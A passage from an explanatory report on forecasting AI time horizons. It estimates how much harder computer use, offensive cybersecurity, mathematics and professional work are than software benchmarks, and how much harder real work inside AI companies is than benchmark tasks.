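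That exception depends on the weight given to computing power. Without that factor, initial training rises to 6.7, above every safety area, and the difference between the two averages grows from 1.2 points to 3.2. The general ranking holds either way, and the forecaster acknowledged being unsure of the weights. But the factors also mix AI's abilities with companies' priorities and other limits on research, so even a perfect ranking of this kind wouldn't be a ranking of difficulty multipliers.

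### Do the features predict what is hard for AI?

This method relies on people being able to tell which features make a task hard for AI. An analysis of METR's tasks tested this by having GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, explore each task's working environment and grade about 25 features. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether an AI could easily check its own score, whether known approaches were enough, and whether the task resembled models' training material.

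The analysis then compared these grades with how hard the tasks were for four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For each task, it took the difference between the models' actual success rate and the rate their time-horizon curves predicted from how long the task takes humans. This difference is close to a multiplier for a single task, since a multiplier of 10 lowers a 50% chance of success to about 12%.

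The features explained very little. The three that the analyst had favoured in advance had small effects with wide error margins, and one effect was in the opposite direction to the one expected. In the wider set, only one feature was statistically significant, and only just, on one of three measures. That feature was whether an AI could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew.

Models do much better on some of METR's tasks than on others of the same length, so there was variation to explain. The grades may have been poor, since the analyst checked only some of them by hand. The suite also contains only tasks that a program can mark, so ease of checking varies far less within it than between software and, say, legal advice. Ease of checking could therefore matter a great deal between fields and still not show up here. The analyst still believes that AI is much stronger on some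 kinds of task than others, and suspects that the main reasons are similarity to training material and the chance to improve an answer step by step.

The result counts against giving precise weights to the usual reasons for expecting a field to be hard, though it doesn't refute the reasons themselves. If a forecaster turns a feedback score of 4 into a multiplier of 12, the tasks where difficulty has been measured best provide no evidence for the 12.

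A later proposal is to record several features of every task instead of relying on human time alone. Its example is two tasks that each take a person two hours, one clearly specified and one vague. If models do worse on the vague one, human time misses part of the difficulty, and a suite of mostly clear tasks will overstate what AI can do at work. The features would include how long a person needs with and without AI, the combined cost of the human and AI work, what someone would pay for the result, and how much information a person has to give the AI along the way. Researchers could then see which features predict failure and look for new ones where the predictions are wrong.

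Plausible features can fail this test too. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark uses real freelance programming jobs with known prices, and price was a poor guide to difficulty. The proposal's preferred feature is the combined cost of human and AI labour, partly because few people will now do a long software task without AI help. However, the cost of AI labour keeps falling, so a task's cost in 2026 can't be compared directly with its cost in 2027. A portfolio is also harder to use in a forecast, because most people can picture a two-hour task more easily than one described by eight numbers.

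### How much do experts disagree?

Experts agree only moderately even about what AI can do today. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far current systems could automate work tasks, with at least two experts rating each task. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The study used extra reviews to keep the ratings for each task close together, so the experts' initial judgements may have differed more.

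Forecasts also differ. When METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance that AI would triple the pace of AI research by 2029, specialists in the field gave 20%, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%.

The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The corresponding date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should hardly be later than the first. AI Impacts combines the two sets of answers into one estimate, partly because people have quoted the task results far more often. Someone collecting multipliers could have the same problem if they asked one group about "legal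 tasks" and another about "the work of a lawyer".

Better multipliers would settle only some of these disputes. Experts surveyed about AI's effect on growth and employment disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

### Why state a guess at all?

Applying METR's trend to another field without a multiplier assumes m = 1, so a forecaster who leaves the multiplier out because these judgements seem too weak is still making a judgement, and usually a poor one. For computer use, for example, METR's measurements implied a factor of about 50. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* argues that horizons depend heavily on the field, and that this is probably the main reason many jobs of ten minutes or an hour remain unautomated, even though models have long had software horizons of that length.

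Critics can also check a stated number. Lifland and Jurkovic published the code and inputs for their forecast, and Lifland revised both of its methods in May 2025 after outside criticism. His median date moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in one and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. They later found a programming error that had shifted the median by about nine months. In December 2025 they added a note saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, which they think is unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

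None of those corrections changed the required horizon or the judged gaps. Critics could test the code and the growth assumptions but had little to test Lifland's ten years against. Forecasters do sometimes revise such numbers. Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one in an update to the AI Futures Model, which replaced the original forecast in December 2025. A published number can also look more certain than it is, especially if people repeat the ten years without the range.

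A multiplier is easier to test if the forecaster states what it implies for today's models. If m is 10 for contract work, the best current models should succeed on about half of four-hour tasks. If m is 1 and the slope is 0.6, they should succeed on about 88%. In a trial of 20 such tasks, that is about 10 successes if m is 10 and about 18 if m is 1, so even a small trial could show which multiplier is closer.

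## How large are the gaps between fields when they are measured?

A few fields have enough tasks with known human times to calculate a multiplier from data. The widest comparison is still METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the July 2025 study behind the factor of 50 for computer use. METR used nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with public scores for many models and at least a rough record of how long the tasks take people. It ran almost no new experiments. The subjects included competition mathematics, science questions, programming contests, computer use, questions about videos, and driving.

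### How to get a horizon from one score

METR's usual method requires the result of every attempt at every task. Most benchmarks publish only one percentage per model, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon h and the slope β. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average in its own software suite. It then searched for the horizon at which the logistic curve, averaged over the benchmark's task lengths, gave the published score. Where a benchmark had separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR fitted the slope as well.

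The calculation is easy to follow for OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 jobs on a Linux computer that Epoch AI describes as simple and realistic. The median job takes a person 112 seconds, but people complete only about 72% of them. METR counts human failures by dividing the time by the success rate, which gives about 155 seconds. In early 2025 the best system scored 42.5%, so its log-odds of success were −0.30. Dividing by 0.6 puts the horizon half a doubling below 155 seconds, at about 109 seconds. The software horizon that Kwa and colleagues measured for o3, 110 minutes, is 60 times longer. (This shortcut treats every job as taking the median time, whereas METR used the spread of times.)

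On multiple-choice questions, a model can be right by luck. METR added a term for this, c, the chance of guessing correctly. In its usual form, the curve becomes:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β × (log2 h − log2 t)))

With four options, the chance of guessing correctly, c, is 0.25. A model that scores 70% on such a test would score 60% without guessing, because (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. Ignoring the guesses would make its horizon about 1.7 times too long. For the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, METR set c at 1/1000.

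METR tested the shortcut on its own software tasks, where it also had the full data. The shortcut's estimates were always within a factor of two of those from the full data, and usually within 25%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, the shortcut turned high scores into horizons that were much too long, because success there falls more steeply with task length than the shortcut assumes. Such errors are largest when a score is far from 50%.

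Some of the human times were also rough. For LiveCodeBench, METR's Thomas Kwa used the times he remembered needing for similar problems while preparing for job interviews. These were 8, 20 and 40 minutes for the three difficulty levels. For one mathematics benchmark, he timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right.

### The results in 2025

Software, mathematics contests and science questions had similar 50% horizons, roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. The horizon for METR's own software tasks was about 100 minutes. Relative to that, a multiplier for mathematics contests or science questions would have been between about 0.5 and 2, which is hard to distinguish from 1 with data this rough.

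Computer use was the exception, with horizons on OSWorld and on WebArena, which tests the use of websites, 40 to 100 times shorter than in the other fields. That range corresponds to lags of 21 to 27 months, which include the 23 months calculated earlier for a factor of 50.

METR decided that a horizon made no sense for videos. A person can skip through a long video to find the answer, and a question about an hour of film may need no more steps than one about a minute. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, and hence a multiplier below 0.1.

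Driving needed a different method. METR used reports from Tesla owners on how far their cars' Full Self-Driving software went before the driver took over. It counted an hour without a takeover as success at an hour-long task. If takeovers come at random at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69. An average of 60 minutes would give a horizon of about 42 minutes.

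This horizon doubled only about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. If software's horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year, the multiplier for driving would grow about fivefold every year. A tenfold improvement would take 13 months in software and five and a half years for Tesla's cars. The data is biased, since owners may use the system only where they expect it to work. METR also thought that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to check.

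### Did computer use stay two years behind?

If computer use trails software by 23 months, its time horizon should reach 100 minutes in about February 2027. The scores since 2025 already show whether it is on course to do so.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for a repaired version of OSWorld. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, fixed more than 300 problems in it in July 2025, so earlier scores aren't strictly comparable. The table applies METR's method to the best score at each date, again treating every task as 155 seconds long. The last column starts at two minutes in March 2025 and doubles every four months.

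| Date | Best verified score | Inferred 50% horizon | Expected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July 2025 | 56.0% | 3.4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Early October 2025 | 69.9% | 6.8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| December 2025 | 72.6% | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| April 2026 | 80.4% | 13 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Late July 2026 | 90.2% | 34 minutes | 31 minutes |

The match is closer than we should expect from such a rough method. Several of these systems wrap a model in extra software, and the December one made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. The horizon in the last row also depends heavily on the assumed slope. A score of 90.2% implies a horizon of nine minutes if the slope is 1.2, but more than seven hours if it is 0.3. A benchmark of two-minute tasks can't measure the horizon of a system that completes nearly all of them.

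A harder benchmark, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), gives a better measurement. Its 108 jobs, such as filing an expense claim from a set of receipts, emails and bank records, have a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In June 2026, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them. Assuming a slope of 0.6, that result implies a horizon of about 20 minutes, compared with the 27 minutes predicted by the four-month trend. Computer use was therefore less than two months behind the trend.

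Opus 4.8 also scored 83.5% on the older test, so its two scores give a check on the slope. The new benchmark's tasks are longer by 5.2 doublings, and the model's log-odds of success are lower by 2.97, which makes the slope 0.57 per doubling. METR had pointed out that two benchmarks in one field allow such an estimate, but warned that the tasks may differ in more than length. The new benchmark's tasks do differ in other ways, because they were chosen for kinds of difficulty that earlier tests had neglected, so the agreement with 0.6 may be partly luck.

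The multiplier between software and computer use has changed little. The best software horizon of the time was 32 times the inferred computer-use horizon in July 2025 and 38 times in December. By June 2026 it was at least 48 times. Only a lower bound is possible for that date because METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure software horizons above 16 hours. A forecaster who adopted METR's factor of 50 in 2025 and kept it would have done well.

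Percentages alone would have been misleading. When the best system scored a little over 40%, Epoch AI expected OSWorld scores above 85% by the end of 2025. Scores had reached 72.6% by then, about the human level, and they passed 85% in July 2026. A score of 85% corresponds to a horizon of 19 minutes, which the four-month trend would have reached in spring 2026. At that point, a reader could also have taken scores near 85% as a sign that the gap to software had closed, even though models were reliably finishing only two-minute jobs.

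The reasons for the gap have changed, but its size has not. In the original OSWorld study, more than 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. *OSWorld 2.0* found that basic control of the screen was no longer the main problem. Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. Longer jobs exposed these weaknesses, and together they had about as large an effect as poor clicking had. The 2025 multiplier, taken from one benchmark, was therefore right, but a forecaster who had attributed it to poor clicking would probably have expected the gap to shrink as clicking improved.

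The multiplier also depends on which score is used. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the jobs in full, but its partial score, which gives credit for each stage completed, was 54.8%. Mistaking the partial score for a success rate would imply a horizon of two hours and a multiplier of about 8. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a page that tracks the benchmark, charts the share of jobs completed in full and provides the partial score in its downloadable data.

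Partial scores have since risen quickly. By early September, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%. These scores don't convert reliably into completion rates, but agents are clearly better at computer use than they were in June. An agent that completes about half the jobs would have a horizon of roughly 100 minutes, which the two-year lag predicts for February 2027.

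### Offensive cybersecurity

Offensive cybersecurity, finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, has had more horizon studies than any other field outside software. The multipliers in these studies range from just over 1 to about 18, mostly because the researchers measured in different ways.

The research note *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (July 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every five months. o3's horizon in software was 110 minutes, which gives a multiplier of about 18.

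But many of the human times came from hacking competitions and were those of the fastest team. A typical expert would need longer. In a discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, its author agreed that this could be a significant reason why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, supports that explanation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that the study covered 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours. At a five-month doubling time, a six-minute horizon in July 2025 would have grown to 16 minutes by the model's release in February 2026, so the new result is about 12 times what the old trend predicts. Models can't have improved that much faster than both studies' trends, so most of the difference must come from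 the tasks, the human times and the test conditions.

Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in software, which gives a multiplier of 3.8 for cybersecurity. The 95% interval for the software horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of 1.7 to 21 for the multiplier.

The measured gap also depends on how much computation the models can use. In these results, each attempt could use up to two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that raising the limit to ten million lengthened the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a multiplier of 1.1 against Opus 4.6's software horizon. The higher limit probably gives the fairer comparison, because METR gave models enough computation in its original software study that more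 would not have helped.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own set of cyber tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of them and estimated how long the rest would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 80% horizons, so the comparison needs an 80% software horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, had an 80% cyber horizon of 16 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% software horizon of 137 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 23 to 34 minutes at the usual ratio between the two. Dividing the software horizon by the cyber horizon gives a multiplier between 1.4 and 2.1.

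AISI's measured doubling times were also similar, at 4.7 months for cybersecurity and 4.2 for software since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the cybersecurity trend. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

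Cybersecurity should have a low multiplier, since METR's suite of software tasks already includes some cybersecurity tasks. The two fields also share many skills, and a program can check results in both.

### Mathematics

For mathematics, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analysed 3,840 attempts by AI models at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems combine mathematics with programming and have a single numerical answer (*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*). The site records how long after publication each person solves a problem. Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest times, because later solvers may have started hours or days after publication.

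The 50% horizon was 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Among record-setting models, it doubled about every 75 days, slightly faster than METR's estimate of 89 days for software since 2024. METR has measured software horizons for several of the same models, so a multiplier can be calculated from one model's horizons in both fields. For example, the multiplier is 4.1 for GPT-5 (137 minutes in software against 34 here) and 3.6 for Opus 4.6.

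Those figures look consistent, but they depend heavily on which people set the human times. This is what happens to Opus 4.6 as the average includes more of the fastest solvers:

| Solvers used for the human time | 50% horizon | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest 1 | 2.7 hours | 4.5 |
| Fastest 5 | 3.4 hours | 3.6 |
| Fastest 10 | 4.3 hours | 2.8 |
| Fastest 20 | 8.4 hours | 1.4 |
| Fastest 50 | 37.5 hours | 0.3 |

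The last rows are too generous to the model, because they count time when people weren't working on the problem. But the top five are too strict for a comparison with software, because they are the quickest in an open worldwide contest, while METR's software times come from professionals with about five years' experience. If the people timed in both fields were of similar standing, the multiplier could easily be 1.

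At 80% reliability, the multiplier also falls to around 2, assuming Opus 4.6's software horizon shrinks by the usual factor of four to six. Its Project Euler horizon shrinks less, from 3.4 hours to 1.3, because its success rate on those problems falls more steeply as they get longer.

Extra software around a model can matter as much as the choice of people. GPT-5's horizon rose from 34 minutes to 86 minutes when a program broke problems into parts and managed repeated tries. The longer horizon would lower GPT-5's multiplier from 4.1 to 1.6, though the comparison covers only the 24 to 28 problems that each version attempted. Some programs of this kind also let the model submit several answers and learn whether each was right.

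These measurements are already out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. The multiplier for mathematics may now be well below 1, but it can't be calculated from results like these. An open problem has no human completion time until a person solves it, and a near-perfect score gives only a lower limit on the model's time horizon.

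### Professional work

Law, finance, management and similar fields still have no horizon as well founded as the one for software. *BRIDGE* (2026) puts leading models at about two hours at 50% reliability and 40 minutes at 80%, on tasks pooled from several benchmarks. The software horizon was about five hours at the start of 2026, so the multiplier at 50% is 2.5. But the study estimated human times from how well models did on the tasks, and a figure for a mixed pool doesn't apply to any one profession.

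A labour-market study by MIT researchers, which Clark also covers, found a 50% horizon of about a week for text-based work in late 2025. That was far longer than the software horizon at the time, which implies a multiplier well below 1. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0, many of them from office, research and creative work, suggest a multiplier of about 50. Estimates for "office work" therefore vary widely with the tasks chosen and with what counts as success.

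Estimated human times are a problem here too. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling, had an experienced finance professional estimate its task times, and the estimates averaged 12.5 hours. Analysts actually took more than 18 hours per task on average, with individual tasks taking from 6.5 to 35 hours. Part of the extra time came from the benchmark's rules about how to do the work. If task lengths in a target field are 31% too short, the field's measured horizon is also 31% too short, and the multiplier is too large by a factor of about 1.4. This error is small compared with the others, and moves a forecast by only two months at a four-month doubling time.

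### The measured multipliers

Each multiplier in this table uses the software horizon from about the same date and at the same reliability as the other field's horizon. Where no published 80% software horizon appears above, the multiplier uses the 50% software horizon divided by four to six.

| Field and date | Task source | Reliability | Horizon | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics and science questions, early 2025 | Existing benchmarks, METR | 50% | 50 to 200 minutes | 0.5 to 2 |
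| Computer use, early 2025 | OSWorld and WebArena, METR | 50% | 1 to 2.5 minutes | 40 to 100 |
| Computer use, December 2025 | OSWorld-Verified, Yutori | 50%, inferred | 8 minutes | 38 |
| Computer use, June 2026 | *OSWorld 2.0* | 50%, inferred | 20 minutes | 48 or more |
| Self-driving, 2025 | Reports from Tesla owners, METR | 50% | Doubles every 20 months | Grows about fivefold a year |
| Cybersecurity, July 2025 | Five benchmarks, fastest-team times | 50% | 6 minutes | 18 |
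| Cybersecurity, autumn 2025 | AISI's own tasks | 80% | 16 minutes | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Cybersecurity, early 2026 | Lyptus Research, two million tokens | 50% | 3.2 hours | 3.8 |
| Cybersecurity, early 2026 | Lyptus Research, ten million tokens | 50% | 10.5 hours | 1.1 |
| Mathematics with programming, August 2025 | Project Euler, GPT-5 | 50% | 34 minutes | 4.1 |
| Mathematics with programming, February 2026 | Project Euler, Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 3.4 hours | 3.6 |
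| Mathematics with programming, February 2026 | Project Euler, Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 1.3 hours | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Pooled benchmarks, early 2026 | *BRIDGE* | 50% | 2 hours | 2.5 |

Outside computer use and driving, only the first cybersecurity estimate is above 5, and it relied on the fastest teams' times. Differences between 1 and 4 mean little because a change in the token limit or the choice of human solvers can produce them. The gap for computer use is too large to result from such choices alone, and it appeared on three different benchmarks.

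### How wide could the gaps be?

*Where's my ten minute AGI?*, a 2025 Epoch AI article, argues that horizons can differ by many orders of magnitude between tasks. Its most striking example is chess, where a similar analysis would have given computers a horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s and would give them about a decade today. A decade of work is about 20,000 hours, which is 600,000 times the two-minute horizon for computer use in early 2025.

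The article acknowledges that its chess figures are speculative, because they assume a relationship between playing strength and thinking time, and no one has measured how people play with ten years to think. The dates when programs surpassed the best human players also show a large gap between games, and they don't depend on that assumption. A program was better than any person at chess by 1997, but not at Go until 2016. METR cites these games as evidence that even small changes in the kind of task can make a large difference to AI.

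Epoch AI also mentions that models can quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read. This example is weaker because a team could divide up the pages, and METR doesn't count such work as one long task.

Besides these differences between fields, the article gives two reasons why many short tasks remained unautomated. The first is reliability. If the logistic curve holds at its extremes, a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability shrinks to less than a minute at 99%. This affects software too, so it changes the multiplier only if the curve's slope differs between fields. The second is that real tasks depend on context, which is part of the gap between benchmarks and real work. For example, an AI can write a good email about a job offer but doesn't know whether its user wants the job.

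METR's main warning about its comparison was that benchmarks over-represent the work AI is good at. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and easy to mark, so developers can easily train on similar tasks. Researchers may also choose subjects where they expect progress soon, since a test that every model fails for years is of little use. Both effects make the measured multipliers too low as a guide to other fields. A forecaster shouldn't simply use a typical value from the table for a field with no benchmark, because the lack of a benchmark is a sign that the work is hard to mark and therefore hard to train on.

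METR gave management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, as examples of fields whose main skills the benchmarks hardly tested. METR also couldn't tell whether fields with short horizons would catch up or stagnate, because computer use was the only such field in its data. Since then, the horizon for computer use has grown at about the same rate as the one for software and remained roughly 50 times shorter.

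## How much harder is real work than benchmark tasks?

The multipliers measured so far compare one benchmark with another. A forecast about everyday work usually needs a second multiplier, even when the work is software. Benchmark tasks have complete instructions, require no knowledge of earlier work and have results that a program can check, and ordinary work often has none of these. This second number, the *real-work multiplier* r, divides the horizon just as m does:

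horizon at work = software horizon / (m × r)

For a forecast about software, m is 1, so only r matters. If the doubling time is four months, r = 10 delays a milestone by 13 months, whatever the value of m.

### The context gap

The best-known evidence for r is a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, who had outside contractors fix problems that METR's staff had already fixed in METR's private code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. They were skilled programmers, so the most likely reason is that they had never seen the code before.

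AI agents tried the same problems. Their time horizon was about what METR's other tasks implied when measured in the hours of the contractors, who were newcomers, but 5 to 18 times shorter when measured in maintainers' hours. So the models weren't unusually bad at real code, and a forecast needs this correction only if L is in maintainers' hours.

In a critique of the study, this factor reduces the 50-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to 3 to 10 minutes for someone who knows the code. According to the critique, combining this correction with a requirement of 80% reliability delays METR's forecast for month-long tasks by more than three years. The delay can be reconstructed by counting doublings of the horizon. The middle of the factor's range, about 9.5, is 3.2 doublings, and a fivefold reduction for reliability is another 2.3. Those 5.6 doublings take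 39 months at seven months each, or 22 months at four months each.

A reply objected that the factor comes from short tasks, of perhaps ten minutes to an hour, for which the maintainers had months of relevant experience. It said a newcomer given a month-long task would typically need two months, or maybe six in a tricky area, but not 5 to 18 months. The reply estimated that existing context makes someone 2 to 4 times faster on such a task, though on some tasks it makes almost no difference. That adds about one doubling to the forecast, or seven months at the older rate.

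The reply is more convincing for long tasks. Suppose a repair takes a maintainer half an hour and takes a newcomer five hours, 10 times as long, because the newcomer spends 4.5 hours learning the code. If the same 4.5 hours of learning were enough for a 40-hour project, the newcomer would take only 1.1 times as long as the maintainer. Larger projects require more learning, so 2 to 4 is a more sensible guess than 1.1. But the factor would stay at 10 only if the learning time grew as fast as the work.

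The critique's author agreed that the factor should shrink, and pointed out that if context matters less on longer tasks, horizons measured in a maintainer's hours have been growing faster than METR's. For instance, suppose the factor is 10 for a task that takes a newcomer 1 hour and 2 for one that takes a newcomer 167 hours. Between those two tasks, the horizon grows 167-fold in newcomers' hours but 835-fold in maintainers' hours, from 6 minutes to 83.5 hours. If METR's horizon doubles every four months, the maintainers' version doubles about every three months.

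Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public code projects. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. With these estimates, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They thought this was partly because the estimates for the easiest problems were shorter than the times contractors took, which would make weaker models' horizons look too short and growth look too fast.

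The reply also conceded that context would matter in the meantime. A model with a horizon of 8 to 32 hours, measured by how long tasks take newcomers, would be much less useful to an experienced team than its horizon implies, so it would speed up AI research less.

### Messy tasks

Missing context is only one difference between benchmarks and real work. Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty and conditions that change while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Looking at failed attempts, the researchers noticed that models struggled most when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

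Performance improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the suite, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau on the messier half. If that held for real work, r would stay roughly constant and would delay every forecast by the same amount. However, even METR's messier tasks were fairly tidy. Few if any involved negotiating with other people or searching a large company's files. To find out how models do on messier work, researchers have to look at the tasks people give models on the job.

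### What OpenAI found inside its own research teams

AI companies can see such work because their own researchers now delegate so much of it to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examines tasks that people in the company's research organisation, including staff who build infrastructure or manage projects, gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and each task's length is an estimate of how long it would take a person. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

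This differs from METR's procedure at almost every step. Nobody repeats the tasks under timed conditions. OpenAI's researchers choose the tasks themselves, and they have reason to choose ones they expect an agent to manage. Excluding unclear outcomes probably removes a lot of vague work, where models tend to be weakest. Both the selection and the exclusion should make agents look better than they would on a random sample of research work.

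In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Two success rates are just enough to fit METR's logistic curve. The table uses one task length for each group, the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

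| Month (2026) | 2 to 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 0.69 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 0.46 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon for October was 2.2 hours, about 18 times shorter than the 40 hours that press reports give for recent models on METR's tasks. This ratio is a direct estimate of r for research and programming at an AI company. It is close to Lifland's 2025 estimate of a factor of 20 between METR's tasks and real software work, but his figure was for much longer projects and an expert's hours, so the agreement may be partly luck.

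The 80% horizons in the table are much less certain than the 50% ones, because estimating them requires extending the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data. If the October success rate on two- to four-hour tasks were 43% or 49% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 6 or 31 minutes. The 50% horizon would only move to 1.6 or 2.7 hours.

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, if the curve holds for tasks that short. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks also changed over the period. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would exaggerate the improvement, or begun delegating harder ones, which would hide some of it.

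### What counts as success at work

OpenAI's figures also depend on whether it counts tasks completed with human help. In the six months before its September report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If the same were true in October, agents would have completed 35% of those tasks alone and over 70% when tasks completed with help are included. Counting those tasks would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about five if the slope is 0.6, or about nine if it is 0.46.

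METR's agents get no help, so the unassisted rate is the fairer comparison. But researchers may intervene for reasons other than model failure, such as to say which dataset they meant or because they have changed their minds about what they want. A benchmark task would have included that information from the start. These interventions belong in r because incomplete instructions are part of real work, but they would matter less to an employer whose staff have time to answer questions.

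This is also why OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, even though its agents' 80% horizon was only minutes. The intern works under a person's direction. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's list prices. People evidently find it worthwhile to delegate tasks that agents often fail, presumably because they can easily spot many of the failures and try again.

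The average combines kinds of work with very different results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If both kinds of task took people equally long and the slope were 0.6, the horizon for the checks would be 16 times longer than for the inference code. The inference tasks are probably longer, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, the company-wide r may not apply to a forecast for one type of programming.

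### Naam's comparison

Naam, whose ratios of 33 and 41 appeared earlier, used OpenAI's figures and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that popular AI forecasts are badly wrong. He compared three kinds of benchmark-based estimate with the companies' internal horizons, all at 80% reliability.

| Benchmark-based estimate | Ratio to OpenAI's horizon | Ratio to Google's horizon |
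|---|---|---|
| For the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| From the AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| For the best model on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

We can recover the internal horizons from the last row. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's figure is reasonably close to the 16 minutes calculated above from the two success rates. The two companies' figures are also within a third of each other despite their different staff and models, which makes a fluke at either one less likely. If the same internal horizons underlie the first row, the benchmark-based estimates for the companies' own models were a little over six hours.

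The first row gives the best estimate of r in the table because both sides of the comparison describe the same model. The other rows reflect more than r. The last row compares a company's internal horizon with an estimate for the strongest model available anywhere, so the ratio includes that model's lead, a factor of about four, as well as the gap between benchmarks and real work. The AI 2027 row tests a particular forecast, which could be wrong about the benchmark trend, the gap or both.

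Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. The March and October success rates also suggest a widening gap. Over those seven months, a horizon that doubled every four months would have grown 3.4-fold. The internal 80% horizon in the table above grew only 1.3-fold, so r would have risen by a factor of 2.6. The internal 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so r would have risen by a factor of only 1.3. The evidence for a widening gap is therefore strong for jobs that need dependable results, but weak where an even chance of success is good enough.

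The gap also depends on the reliability level. The October data gave an r of 18 at 50% reliability, while Naam's r was 33 at 80%. Agents' success rate falls more gradually with task length at OpenAI than on METR's suite, so tasks there must be much shorter for agents to get from 50% to 80% success.

### Is the benchmark side of the ratio right?

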